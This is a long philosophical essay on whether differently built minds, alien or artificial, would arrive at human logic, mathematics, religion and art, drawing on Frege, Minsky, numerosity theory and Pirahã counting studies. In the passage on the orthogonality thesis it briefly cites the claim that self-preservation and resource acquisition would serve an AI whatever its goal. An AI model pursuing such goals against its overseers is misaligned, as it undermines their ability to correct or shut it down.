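# Would a Different Kind of Mind Arrive at Human Reasoning, Religion and Art?

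## What it would mean for another mind to reproduce human thought

Humans reason about things nobody can see or touch, such as numbers and the rules of valid inference. They also worship gods and other unseen powers, and make songs, pictures and stories that have no obvious use. It is an open question whether a different kind of mind would do the same. That mind might belong to an animal that evolved on another planet, or be a computer program with no body and no ancestors. Philosophy and evolutionary biology both bear on the question, and now that machines prove theorems and write poems, researchers can also try to answer part of it by observation.

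A feature of human thought is contingent if it depends on particular facts about human evolution, bodies or history, so that a different reasoner might lack it. It is convergent if reasoners of different origins reach it because of what the world is like or what the task requires. Mathematics could turn out to be convergent and art contingent, or the reverse, and neither result would determine whether religion is convergent or contingent.

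### Conclusion, practice and motive

Saying that another mind "has" mathematics, religion or art can mean at least three things. It may reach the same conclusions as humans, such as a theorem, a law of nature or a doctrine. It may have the same practice, meaning that a human observer would recognise what it does as mathematics, religion or art, whatever the content. Or it may have the same motive, and value the activity for its own sake as many people do. In each field, a mind could share one of these with humans without sharing the others.

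On 8 September 2026, mathematicians at OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents under their direction had settled a question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). The agents found that a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, a point where the solution stops being smooth. The question had been open for roughly 90 years, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The proof came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each logical step. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team later showed that the Lean code does not match the written paper, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reported, but Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution.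 If he is right, the agents have reached a conclusion that human mathematicians must also accept.

It is less clear whether the machine was doing what mathematicians do. William Thurston, a leading geometer, argued in *On proof and progress in mathematics* that mathematicians do more than pile up theorems, and he offered a half-joking definition: "Mathematicians are those humans who advance human understanding of mathematics." Read literally, this excludes every machine. A fairer test is whether anyone, including the machine, comes to understand why the theorem is true. Gamburd (2026) points out in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that the main reward in training such systems is the proof checker's verdict, with nothing extra for a readable proof. When he wrote, soon after the announcement, no one had read the 166-page paper in full, as far as he knew. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence,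 and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) goes further and argues that a proof no human mathematician can understand contributes nothing to what mathematicians are doing.

As for motive, *On AI and Progress in Mathematics* (2026) lists what mathematicians cherish in their work, including intellectual independence, freedom and the pleasure of understanding something for oneself. The Navier–Stokes result is no evidence that the agents felt such pleasure. People at OpenAI gave them the problem, and they could have solved it without caring about fluids or mathematics.

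Religion offers a stranger example. The logician Kurt Gödel left an argument, dated 1970, that a God-like being necessarily exists, and Christoph Benzmüller has spent years running versions of it through theorem provers, programs that search for proofs on their own. Benzmüller (2020), in *A (Simplified) Supreme Being Necessarily Exists, says the Computer*, got the argument down to three axioms about "positive" properties, where a Godlike being is by definition one that has all of them:

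- Being different from oneself is not a positive property.
- Whatever a positive property entails is also positive.
- Any collection of positive properties, taken together, makes a positive property. (It follows that being Godlike is itself positive.)

Suppose that nothing is Godlike. Then the statement "whatever is Godlike is different from itself" is trivially true, because there is no Godlike thing to be a counterexample. Being Godlike therefore entails being different from oneself, which makes being different from oneself positive and contradicts the opening axiom. So something is Godlike, and since the axioms hold in every possible world, the same reasoning works in all of them.

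One of the programs, LEO-II, detected that Gödel's own 1970 axioms contradict each other. Benzmüller (2026), in *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, split the arguments into 294 theorems, and six provers between them proved 227 of these within ten seconds. But a human wrote the axioms, and the program treats "positive" as an undefined symbol. LEO-II does not pray, and nobody would call it religious. Even the doctrine is thin, since the three axioms do not imply that there is only one God. People often recognise each other as religious without sharing a doctrine, as Christians and Hindus do despite rejecting much of what the other believes.

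In art, the nearest equivalent to reaching the same conclusion is making a similar work or agreeing that something is beautiful. A language model (a program that learns to write from very large amounts of human text) can write a sonnet on request that may look much like a human one. But in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), Heylighen describes these systems as making things for others and taking their goals from the user's prompt, which would mean that the wish for a sonnet was the user's. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), by contrast, the essayist Scott Alexander imagines machines that settle the galaxy and make art that people could understand no better than a caveman could understand *Ulysses*. These machines would share the human practice of making art, but their works would have none of the familiar content. An essay on the wiki of LJUDMILA, a digital arts association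 in Ljubljana, deals directly with motive, namely whether superintelligent machines would find making and appreciating art worthwhile by their own standards.

### What counts as a general reasoner, and what it would want

The interesting claim is that any *sufficiently general* reasoner would arrive at human reasoning, religion and art, but "general" has more than one meaning. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines artificial general intelligence as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures it with the kind of test batteries that psychologists use on people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. The definition is also a poor fit for this question because a machine that passes tests built around human abilities is already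 human-like in those respects, so finding human-like reasoning in it would be no surprise. The definition also leaves out acting on one's own initiative. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that it does not settle whether performing when prompted is enough, so a system that does mathematics only when asked might pass.

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence and arrived at a broader one, which *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) quotes: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Because it does not refer to humans, it is the better starting point here, but it is also very permissive. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter chose not to include any limit on resources such as time, so a reasoner could qualify by working through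 cases at enormous length where a person, short of time and memory, would look for a theory. Henri Poincaré, whom Gamburd quotes, thought the purpose of a proof was to spare people this labour. A reasoner that could do all this work might know a great many human theorems without ever developing anything that looks like human mathematics.

The definition also requires an agent to have goals. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* says that without any objective, an agent's intelligence would have no observable consequences. But the definition does not require any particular goal. David Hume had made a similar point when he called reason the slave of the passions, meaning that reason helps us get what we want but does not make us want it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its modern form in 2012 as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence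 can be combined with more or less any final goal.

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Olle Häggström's *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) pairs Bostrom's thesis with the claim that some instrumental goals, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, would serve an intelligent AI almost regardless of its final goal. Motive therefore has to be considered separately, because many different reasoners might take up measurement or physics as a means without needing to enjoy it.

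Critics have attacked the separation of intelligence from goals in several ways. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong version of the thesis, on which nearly any pairing of intelligence and final goal is possible in any environment, from a weak one, on which each pairing is possible in some environment. The paper offers counterexamples only to the strong version, and they depend on the AI's environment. They still give some support to the idea that different minds would converge on similar goals, because an environment that rules out some goals for one reasoner may rule them out for others.

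*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) suggests counting the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing as a form of intelligence. If so, a very intelligent reasoner could not want just anything. But the suggestion leaves open what makes a goal worth pursuing, and two reasoners who begin with different concerns might both reflect carefully and still reach very different conclusions. Heylighen argues that an intelligence without values would be overwhelmed by possibilities, since values pick out the few considerations that are relevant. He may well be right, but his argument shows only that a reasoner needs some values, not that it needs human ones. The values he finds in language models came from human writing.

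### Where likeness comes from

When two minds think alike, the similarity can come from a shared world, a shared task or a shared origin. Two peoples who have never met will both find that three pebbles and two pebbles make five, because pebbles behave that way everywhere. People who have to divide fields fairly among heirs need a way to measure land, and their methods will be similar because the task is the same. A pupil may do long division the way her teacher does because she learned it from him.

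Only a shared world and a shared task can produce convergence, because convergence means reaching the same result from different starting points, and minds with a shared origin did not have those. One way to distinguish convergence from shared origin is to ask what would have happened if human thought had been different. A model that learned from human poems would presumably not rhyme if no human poet had ever used rhyme. Another reasoner could still discover that there are infinitely many prime numbers, because that is true whether or not any human has noticed it.

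*Copied similarity* is likeness that common ancestry or training on human work can explain. It is not evidence of convergence, but it isn't evidence against it either, because a mind may copy what it would eventually have found on its own.

Human universals and language models are both weak evidence of how a different kind of mind would think. A practice found in every human culture may still depend on the one kind of brain those cultures share. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue against building superintelligent AI, point out in *Human Values Are Contingent* that all human minds have a sense of humour, but that it would be a failure of imagination to infer that all possible minds do. Language models don't have human brains, but they learn from human text and, as Heylighen says, absorb human values along with human knowledge.

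Even the Navier–Stokes proof is partly copied from human work. Gamburd says the machine assembled its strategy from a research programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had pursued for several years with pencil and paper. The theorem would be true without their work, but the machine apparently relied on it to find the proof. The number theorist Peter Sarnak has proposed a cleaner test, which Gamburd recounts, in which a prover is given no outside data or theory and asked whether a famous conjecture is true. Sarnak expects the prover to fail.

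### Physics, art and the robot arm

Much of the argument about religion and art depends on how they evolved, and it uses three terms from biology. An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped its bearers' ancestors to survive or reproduce. A by-product is a trait that exists only because it comes along with an adaptation. Bones, for example, are white because of the minerals that make them hard, and the whiteness itself has no benefit. Sexual selection is selection through success in getting mates, and it favours traits that the other sex prefers, like the peacock's tail, or that help an animal to beat its rivals, like antlers. An adaptation to a problem that every reasoner faces could well appear again elsewhere, but a by-product of the primate brain probably requires a primate brain, and a trait that arose to win mates requires a species that has mates.

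Alexander's essay divides human pursuits along these lines. He thinks some follow from any goal. Even a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only final goal is to make as many paper clips as possible, would want to study physics, if only to build better paper-clip machinery. But if art comes mostly from signalling drives, the urge to display one's qualities to others, then AIs that are not separate individuals in the way people are might never have it. He takes music to be a "spandrel", or by-product, of how the human brain happens to work. Art and music might both disappear from an AI ruthlessly optimised for one goal.

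The division is a useful starting point, but it is conditional, and Alexander does not argue for the signalling theory or the claim about music. His physics example is also narrower than it may seem. The paper-clip machine would share human conclusions about matter and energy, and perhaps something like the practice of research, but not the human motive for it. In his pessimistic story, the machine does science only so far as science yields more paper clips. Alexander does not mention religion in the passage.

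Yudkowsky and Soares go further and argue that humanity's higher ideals in general depend on the details of primate history. One of their examples is empathy, as when people wince because someone else has dropped a rock on a toe. They suggest that ancestral primates needed to predict one another, and that natural selection reused each primate's own brain to simulate its neighbours' brains. The simulation was not kept separate from the primate's own feelings, so it felt a little of its neighbour's pain. In the terms above, empathy began as something close to a by-product. Yudkowsky and Soares call this evolutionary story a guess and say that the real one is probably more complicated. An AI does not start out with a humanlike brain that it could reuse in this way, so it has to learn about people from scratch, as something unlike itself.

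They also point to accidents of culture. The belief that all souls are equal before God helped end slavery, and they doubt we can assume that humanity would have got there another way.

A robot arm offers a useful comparison. Someone who had studied only biological arms might expect a mechanical one to need soft skin and blood vessels, since every working arm they had seen had both. Biological arms have these features for good reasons, but those reasons depend on what evolution can easily produce. A robot arm is made of hard metal, runs on electricity and works perfectly well. A feature can therefore be vital to the human version of something without being necessary to every version. Some features are still necessary, and a robot arm has joints because anything that reaches and grips has to bend somewhere. The dispute over reasoning, religion and art is about which of their features are necessary,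 as joints are to an arm, and which only the human version needs, as a human arm needs blood. The analogy can't settle that dispute.

In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind can do the same work as a human feeling without having that feeling, and they develop the argument at length for curiosity. They reject several forms of the opposing hope, that intelligence brings other human traits with it. On this view, a sufficiently smart AI would surely be conscious, and so would come to care about the suffering of others. It would value novelty, since a mind that keeps repeating itself is hardly intelligent, and it would be fair, because cheats lose partners. It would also have a sense of beauty, because beauty helps mathematicians find new results and musical taste helps groups coordinate and remember.

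The hope is easiest to test where it concerns beauty in mathematics. If finding deep proofs requires a sense of beauty, provers that lack one should get stuck. The mathematician Timothy Gowers surveyed the machines' successes in August 2026 and found that most were counterexamples, which the systems had found by drawing on wide knowledge and trying many paths that a human would have thought unpromising. He is waiting for a proof whose method is surprising at first but seems beautiful and natural in hindsight. When Gamburd reported this in September, nobody had yet judged the Navier–Stokes proof by that standard.

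## Philosophical arguments about whether logic and mathematics bind every reasoner

Logic is probably the strongest candidate for a part of human thought that no mind could do without. It is hard to picture a mind that accepts "every whale is a mammal" and "this is a whale" but sees no reason to conclude that this is a mammal. Perhaps no such mind is possible, or perhaps it is hard to picture only because we have human minds. Philosophers have argued about which it is since Descartes in the seventeenth century.

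### Can a mind reason without our logic?

Many nineteenth-century logicians accepted psychologism, the view that the laws of logic are generalisations about how human minds move from one thought to the next. On this view, a different species could have a different logic without either species being wrong. The German logician Gottlob Frege attacked psychologism in the foreword to *The Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893). He argued that psychologists can find out what people take to be true, but a falsehood that every human being believed would still be false. A law such as "everything is identical to itself" concerns what is true, so no fact about brains could make it true or false.

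Frege imagined beings whose laws of thought contradict ours and who act on those laws. A believer in psychologism has to say that their laws hold for them and ours for us. Frege thought they would instead be showing a new kind of madness. Broadview Press' *The Reasoning of Other Cultures and Past Cultures* (2011) raises the prior question of whether such beings are possible. Suppose they often say something we translate as "A and B" but then refuse to accept A. That would be a good reason to think we have mistranslated "and".

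Conant (1991), in *The Search for Logically Alien Thought*, traces this problem from Descartes through Kant and Frege to Wittgenstein. Frege seems to hold both that beings who break the laws of logic reason badly and that they aren't reasoning at all, and these views are incompatible. The first implies that alien logic is possible, though the aliens are mistaken. Under the second, every reasoner shares our logic, but only because we define reasoners that way. Metapsychology's *The Logical Alien*, a review of a later book on Conant's essay, raises the question of whether we would still call what such beings do thinking. We could settle that question with a definition, but the definition wouldn't show what lives on another planet. Something there might build ships even though we wouldn't call it a thinker.

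It is also hard to say which laws are binding. In 1902 Bertrand Russell found that one of the basic laws in Frege's own book leads to a contradiction, and some mathematicians reject laws that most others accept. Intuitionists, who follow the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, do not assume that every statement is either true or false. This leads them to object to some widely accepted proofs, such as one showing that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. If √2 to the power √2 is rational, it is an example. If it is irrational, raising it to the power √2 gives 2, which makes this second power an example. Most mathematicians accept this proof, but an intuitionist objects that it never establishes which of the two examples is the real one. Intuitionists are capable reasoners who do a great deal of mathematics, so a logic that every reasoner shares would have to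 contain fewer laws than the one in most textbooks.

Thomas Nagel defends a core of this kind in *The Last Word* (1997). Suppose someone says that people accept the inference about whales only because evolution built their brains that way. To reach this conclusion, she had to trust her own ability to weigh evidence and draw inferences. If her doubt about reasoning were justified, she would lose her grounds for it. Nagel concludes that we can't study basic logic purely from the outside, as we might study a national custom, because we use it in every thought we have about it.

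Nagel's argument shows that we can't coherently give up our basic logic. This is a good reply to someone who says that logic is merely a human habit, but we can predict much less from it about other minds than it may seem, because another creature might still get by without our logic. The laws of logic might hold even for creatures that never follow them, just as a speed limit binds drivers who ignore it.

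Donald Davidson came closer to a claim about what other minds are like. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he asked what could show both that a creature has thoughts and that they are wholly unlike ours. He argued that to treat its noises as speech, we have to match them with the circumstances in which it makes them and work out what it believes. This requires us to assume that most of its beliefs are true by our standards, because otherwise nothing would connect its words to the world. Any evidence that the creature has a language is therefore also evidence that we can translate much of it.

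Davidson's argument shows, at most, that another mind couldn't differ from ours completely. A translator who shares a thousand ordinary beliefs with an alien can still find that it has no idea of probability, or that it has an idea we lack. Nagel also thought that Davidson had confused what exists with what we could recognise. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986) he imagined a species whose adults never develop beyond the mental age of a nine-year-old. If one of them used Davidson's reasoning, it would conclude that its kind could come to understand every thought, and it would be wrong, because they could never understand general relativity.

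### Minsky's argument from simple machines

Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, offered a different sort of reason to expect agreement in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985). He calls his arguments very weak, but they are unusually concrete and rest on two principles.

According to Minsky's economics principle, every problem-solver has to manage limited time, space and materials. Minsky thinks this will lead any intelligence to develop symbols for objects, causes and goals. A scene with 50 features contains about a quadrillion combinations of them. A creature that could only remember entire scenes would never meet the same one twice, so it would learn nothing. If it divides scenes into objects that recur, it can use what it learned about a rock the next time it sees one.

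According to the sparseness principle, evolution and learning both try simple things first, and for some purposes there are very few simple solutions. Anything else that works in a similar way is either equivalent to one of these solutions or vastly more complicated. Different searchers will therefore find the same idea.

Minsky's evidence for sparseness came from Turing machines, imaginary computers that read and write symbols on a strip of tape according to a finite table of rules. He and his student Daniel Bobrow set out to list them all, starting with the smallest, and observe what each did. Among the first few thousand, some stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all counted, in effect, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one symbol longer. Minsky thinks that any different method of counting would need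 a much more complicated machine, so a growing mind would find the ordinary method many times before it found another.

Minsky also asks the reader to imagine removing 4 from arithmetic, so that 5 comes straight after 3. Counting two steps on from 2 now leads to 3 and then 5, so 2 + 2 = 5. This makes 5 an even number, and 5 + 5 has to be 9. Once arithmetic is consistent again, 5 has the role 4 used to have, and only the names have changed. Merging two numbers does more damage. If 139 and 145 are the same number, then 6 is zero and 4 + 5 is 3. Minsky calls such systems useless for keeping track of real things.

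That last remark is too strong, since we count hours this way when we say that five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. A creature whose life followed tides and seasons might learn clock arithmetic first. But the rest of the argument has a rigorous version. Richard Dedekind proved in 1888 that any two systems with a first number, a new number after each one, and no numbers that counting can't reach have exactly the same structure, so anyone who starts from endless counting gets the same primes.

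Minsky's third example is less secure. As a schoolboy he looked for numbers with three signs instead of two, failed, and later decided that no such numbers exist. But something like them can be made from three arrows that start at one point and are evenly spaced around a circle, if equal steps along all three cancel out, as a step forward and a step back cancel on a line. Addition and multiplication both work. The result is the complex numbers, which mathematicians had already reached by another route, and some of these numbers need two of the signs at once. So Minsky was wrong that the search had to fail, although the answer is still one of his isolated islands.

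A bigger worry is that the choice of Turing machines helped produce the result. A machine that moves along a tape and writes one mark at a time is already well suited to making strings longer. Stephen Wolfram similarly surveyed the 256 simplest rules for cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change colour according to the colours of their neighbours. Starting from a single black cell, some rules produce nested triangles and others produce patterns that look random. A mind that searched through these rules might know about triangles before it knew about counting. But one of the nested patterns is Pascal's triangle with the odd numbers coloured in, so such a mind could still find arithmetic there.

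Defenders of Minsky can point out that all the standard general-purpose formalisms can compute the same things. What is simple in one is also roughly simple in another, because a program in one language needs only a fixed amount of extra code to run in another. But that fixed amount can easily be larger than the tiny machines that Minsky and Bobrow examined, so this similarity gives the least support to Minsky's argument for the simplest machines, the cases it most depends on.

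Even if every mind discovers counting, a machine that adds marks to a string is far from proving a theorem about primes, and even further from developing geometry or set theory. Minsky admits that sparseness must fail somewhere, because complicated things have many variations. He also says his arguments may apply only to the early stages of a mind's evolution, while it is still concerned with surviving and controlling its surroundings.

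The economics principle also assumes that aliens solve problems roughly as we do. Chow (2008), in *mathematics as formal*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, imagines aliens that resemble bacteria more than people but have machines for transport and weaponry. He thinks they would need some form of memory but finds it less clear that they would need mathematics. Minsky had considered a similar case, coral reefs, and replied that intelligence is distinguished by speed. Flight took a trillion bird-years to evolve, but people developed it in hundreds of person-years. That reply does not work under Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, which sets no time limit. Chow suggests investigating the question experimentally, by building such systems.

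### Bodies, cultures and interests

Minsky's searchers have no bodies, and the linguist George Lakoff and the psychologist Rafael Núñez think this leaves out the source of mathematics. In *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000), they argue that people understand abstract ideas through metaphors drawn from physical experience. Petricek summarises the theory in *Would aliens understand lambda calculus* (2018). People are born with a rough grasp of very small numbers, which they extend by treating numbers as collections of objects or as steps along a path. We get the rule that a + b equals b + a from experiences such as making soup, where adding onions and then carrots gives the same result as adding carrots and then onions. We get the logic of sets from containers, since anything in a glass is also in the jug that holds the glass. Advanced mathematics adds further metaphors to these.

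Petricek applies the theory to aliens. A swarm living on a gas planet might have no experience of boundaries, and so no idea of inside and outside. The sentient ocean in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, which knows of no other being, might have only the number one.

The examples are less alien than they look. A swarm could count its members, and the ocean in Lem's novel could count the two suns its planet circles. Realists think that mathematical truths hold whether or not anyone knows them. They can also repeat Frege's reply to psychologism, that how people came to believe that a + b equals b + a is a separate question from whether it is true. The soup example supports the realist, because adding onions to carrots gives the same total as adding carrots to onions, whatever metaphors the cook uses. Lakoff and Núñez have a stronger case with ideas that no experience supplies directly, such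 as an infinite collection. They say that we think of one by imagining an endless process as though it had a final result, and a mind with different experience might not take that step.

Petricek also questions a common sign of discovery, that different people find the same thing independently. Lambda calculus is a notation for functions that underlies some programming languages, and its rules match those of a branch of logic and a branch of algebra. The computer scientist Philip Wadler takes this as a sign that people discovered lambda calculus rather than invented it. Petricek replies that modern logic and lambda calculus both grew out of one community's effort to give mathematics secure foundations. If so, some of the match was copied rather than found independently.

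The sociologist David Bloor looked for alternative forms of mathematics in human history. In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976) he discusses the ancient proof about the square root of 2. Suppose that √2 equals a fraction p/q in lowest terms. Then p² = 2q², so p is even, say p = 2r. It follows that q² = 2r², so q is also even, which contradicts the assumption that the fraction was in lowest terms. A modern reader concludes that √2 is an irrational number, but the Greeks, who thought of numbers as collections of units, concluded that it isn't a number at all. Bloor takes such cases to show that social conventions enter into mathematics itself.

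A realist will answer that the two readers agree on everything the proof establishes, since both accept that no fraction squared gives 2. They differ only over whether to call the square root of 2 a number. Bloor's example is still useful, because this choice greatly affected later mathematics. The Greeks built their theory of such magnitudes in geometry, while later mathematicians built theirs by extending arithmetic. If alien mathematics differed from ours only this much, we would probably still find it very hard to read.

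Nicholas Rescher argued in *Extraterrestrial Science* (1985) that aliens could live under the same laws of nature as we do and still have a very different science. Science depends on the questions people ask, which depend on what they can sense and what they care about. Jellyfish-like creatures in a soupy sea, with few solid objects to measure, might compare quantities without giving them numbers. Their geometry might deal with how flexible things connect rather than with their size and shape.

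The aliens in Rescher's argument have different interests from ours but don't disagree with us about anything, and a realist can easily accept that. She can add that whole numbers tend to reappear. For example, a current can only circle an island a whole number of times, and a standing wave between two rocks has a whole number of humps. But Rescher can fairly doubt that the jellyfish would find such facts worth noticing.

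Justin Clarke-Doane's *Morality and Mathematics: The Evolutionary Challenge* (2012) challenges the common view that natural selection tuned our mathematical beliefs to the truth. On that view, an ancestor who thought that 1 + 1 = 0 would have failed to avoid a second lion. Clarke-Doane points out that the danger doesn't depend on any truths about numbers. If there is exactly one lion behind the bush, exactly one behind the rock and none behind both, then there is one lion and a different lion, and no others. Logicians can express this fully without mentioning the number two, and it is enough to explain why ancestors who could add survived. Whether numbers also exist as objects made no difference to anyone's chances of survival.

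That is a problem for a realist who believes in such objects and thinks that evolution put us in touch with them. It is much less of a problem for the idea that different minds would converge on the same mathematics. Numbers of predators add up the same way on other planets, so animals there would face the same pressure to get sums right, whether or not numbers exist. A realist can reply to Clarke-Doane by adopting pluralism, the view that every consistent mathematical theory is true of its own subject. Clarke-Doane takes this option seriously in his later work. If pluralism is right, false mathematical beliefs are hard to hold, but two reasoners can both be right while studying different things.

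### Are there as many even numbers as whole numbers?

There is a simple argument for each answer. Each whole number can be paired with its double, with no even number left over. Two collections that pair off exactly are the same size, so there are as many even numbers as whole numbers. But the even numbers are only some of the whole numbers, and a whole is greater than its part, so there must be fewer even numbers than whole numbers. These two rules never conflict for finite collections. If both held for infinite collections, the collection of even numbers would be the same size as the collection of whole numbers and also smaller than it, and therefore smaller than itself.

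*Measuring the Size of Infinite Collections of Natural Numbers* (Mancosu, 2009) traces responses to the conflict. The ninth-century mathematician Thabit ibn Qurra held that the even numbers are half of all numbers and the multiples of three are a third, because every third number is a multiple of three. Robert Grosseteste defended unequal infinities in England around 1220. Scholars in the Latin West seem to have noticed the problem without knowing the earlier Greek and Arabic discussions, which is some evidence that the puzzle is easy to find. Galileo used square numbers to make the same point in 1638, and decided that we can't meaningfully compare infinite sizes (*On the limits of comparing subset sizes within ℕ*, 2024). Giuseppe Peano apparently thought that there is only one infinite size, according to *Alternative Conceptions of the Infinite* (2025). Bernard Bolzano kept the rule that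 a whole is larger than any of its parts. Georg Cantor chose pairing in the late nineteenth century, and most mathematicians followed him.

These people disagreed even though they all had human brains. Kurt Gödel, whose argument for a Godlike being Benzmüller tested with his provers, believed that Cantor's choice was the only possible one. He reasoned that the number of things in a collection can't depend on their colour or position. If two collections pair off one to one, we could in theory change each member of one until it was indistinguishable from its partner in the other. The two collections would then be exactly alike, so they must have had the same number of members before the changes.

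Mancosu's reply is that a consistent alternative now exists. Fred Katz developed one theory that keeps the rule about wholes and parts in his doctoral thesis of 1981. Vieri Benci, Mauro Di Nasso and Marco Forti later built another, the theory of numerosities. It relies on what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Numerosities* calls counting by groups. Go along the whole numbers and, at each point, write down how many members of a collection have turned up so far:

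| Counting up to | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All whole numbers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Even numbers | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Odd numbers | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The size of a collection depends on its entire row. The evens are smaller than the whole numbers because their row is lower from the second column onwards. In every column, the entries for the evens and the odds add up to the entry for the whole numbers, as they should.

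Comparing the evens with the odds is harder, because the two rows agree in some columns and differ in others. To settle this, the theory uses an ultrafilter, a rule specifying which sets of columns count. For any set of columns, either that set counts or the remaining columns do, and these choices must be consistent with each other. If columns 0, 2, 4 and so on count, the evens are always one ahead in those columns, so there is one more even number than odd numbers, and the total number of whole numbers is odd. If columns 1, 3, 5 and so on count instead, there are equally many evens and odds, and the total is even. The idea of counting doesn't determine which ultrafilter to choose. The full theory also needs a special kind of ultrafilter whose existence the standard axioms of set theory can neither prove nor refute.

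Cantor's theory doesn't have these drawbacks, but numerosities obey the ordinary laws of arithmetic. Adding one to a numerosity makes it bigger, whereas adding one to an infinite number in Cantor's theory leaves it unchanged. In *Galileo's paradox and numerosities*, Błaszczyk gives a simplified version in which Galileo's square numbers also have a definite size. If the whole numbers have size α, the squares have size √α, rounded down.

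Gödel's argument fails for numerosities at its first step, which assumes that the size of a collection doesn't depend on the position of its members. With numerosities, moving the members of an infinite collection changes where they appear in the count, and this can change the collection's size. Mancosu observes that Gödel's assumption already contains Cantor's answer.

Reasoners can choose different rules for comparing infinite collections, but the consequences of each rule are not a matter of taste. Anyone who measures size by pairing has to conclude that there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, and anyone who holds that a whole is greater than any of its parts has to conclude that there are fewer. No reasoner can consistently apply both rules to infinite collections. These conditional results are strong candidates for what different kinds of minds would agree on. An alien who calls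 the evens fewer and a human who calls them equally numerous need not disagree, because each can work through the other's theory and check it. Cantor partly recognized this when he wrote that the whole numbers have "more reality" than the even numbers, although their number is the same.

It is much less certain that other reasoners would choose the same starting rules, or care about infinite collections at all. Most mathematicians prefer Cantor's theory because it is useful in the rest of mathematics. For instance, it shows that there are more points on a line than whole numbers, and that almost all of those points correspond to numbers that are not solutions to any ordinary algebraic equation. The logician Jeremy Avigad told Mancosu that he would judge the rival theories by how deep their ideas are and how they interact with other parts of mathematics. By that standard, aliens who study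 lines and curves much as we do would have a good reason to discover Cantor's theory, though Rescher's jellyfish might not.

### Puzzles about the mind

Reasoners might also share the same confusions. In *On Alien Philosophy* (2017), the novelist and philosopher R. Scott Bakker argues that intelligent aliens would probably share our philosophical puzzles about the mind, because evolution would have left them with the same blind spots. The blog Conscious Entities (2015) discusses an earlier online version of his argument.

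Bakker begins with Aristotle, who argued that if the Earth moved, the stars should appear to shift against each other, as trees do when we pass them on a train. They don't appear to shift, so he concluded that the Earth stands still. His reasoning was good, but he didn't know how far away the stars are, and he had no sign that he was missing anything. Bakker argues that aliens whose senses evolved for finding food and mates would make the same mistake.

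He then applies this to the mind. Social aliens would need to predict one another, and since they couldn't see inside each other's heads, they would use shortcuts such as attributing beliefs and desires. When they turned these shortcuts on themselves, they would get useful answers but no information about the processes that produced them. They could easily decide that their minds aren't physical, or wonder how a thought can be about anything. Bakker expects aliens to have philosophers who worry about these questions for much the same reasons ours do.

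The argument depends on the aliens having our limits. A mind that could inspect its own workings in detail might never find them puzzling. Utopia or Dystopia's *Do Extraterrestrials Philosophize?* (2015) points out that Bakker also starts from two positions few philosophers hold. These are eliminativism, which denies that the mind contains beliefs and desires as we ordinarily picture them, and his own Blind Brain Theory, which traces that picture to how little the brain can detect about itself. Conscious Entities presents a more hopeful view than Bakker's of escaping the confusion, because people eventually worked out that the Earth moves and can study the mind from the outside in the same way.

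One reader of the blog raised an objection very like Nagel's, that if our minds are so bad at understanding themselves, we can't trust the reasoning that led Bakker to say so. Bakker answered that people can't tell what stars are made of with the naked eye, but they can find out with better instruments. His reply works only because he doesn't question ordinary inference. He doubts what people learn through introspection, and he needs logic to explain why.

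## What other cultures and other species show about number and inference

We have no alien mathematicians to study. The nearest substitutes are human societies that developed mathematics with little or no contact with each other, and animals whose brains evolved separately from ours. Differences between human societies are more informative than similarities, which may only reflect the kind of brain all people share. If some people manage without something, then not every reasoner needs it.

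### Counting without number words

The Pirahã, a people of a few hundred who hunt, fish and gather in the Brazilian Amazon, seem to have no word for any exact number. Michael Frank and colleagues tested this in 2008 with spools of thread. When they laid out spools one at a time, people called the first *hói*, which earlier researchers had translated as "one". But when they started with ten spools and took them away one by one, some people were already saying *hói* when six were left. The word probably means something like "few".

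Frank's team then asked 14 adults to match a row of four to ten spools with the same number of balloons. When the row stayed in view, people could put a balloon next to each spool, and they made almost no mistakes. When the researchers hid the row, or dropped the spools one by one into a can, the answers were only roughly right, and the errors grew with the number of spools. The success at simple matching is disputed, because Peter Gordon had found errors on that task in 2004, and so did Caleb Everett and Keren Madora in 2012. Everett and Madora suggested that Frank's participants had already had some lessons about number.

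Frank's team later had English speakers do similar tasks while repeating recorded speech aloud, which stopped them from counting under their breath. The English speakers made the same kind of mistakes as the Pirahã, so these mistakes aren't evidence of a different kind of brain.

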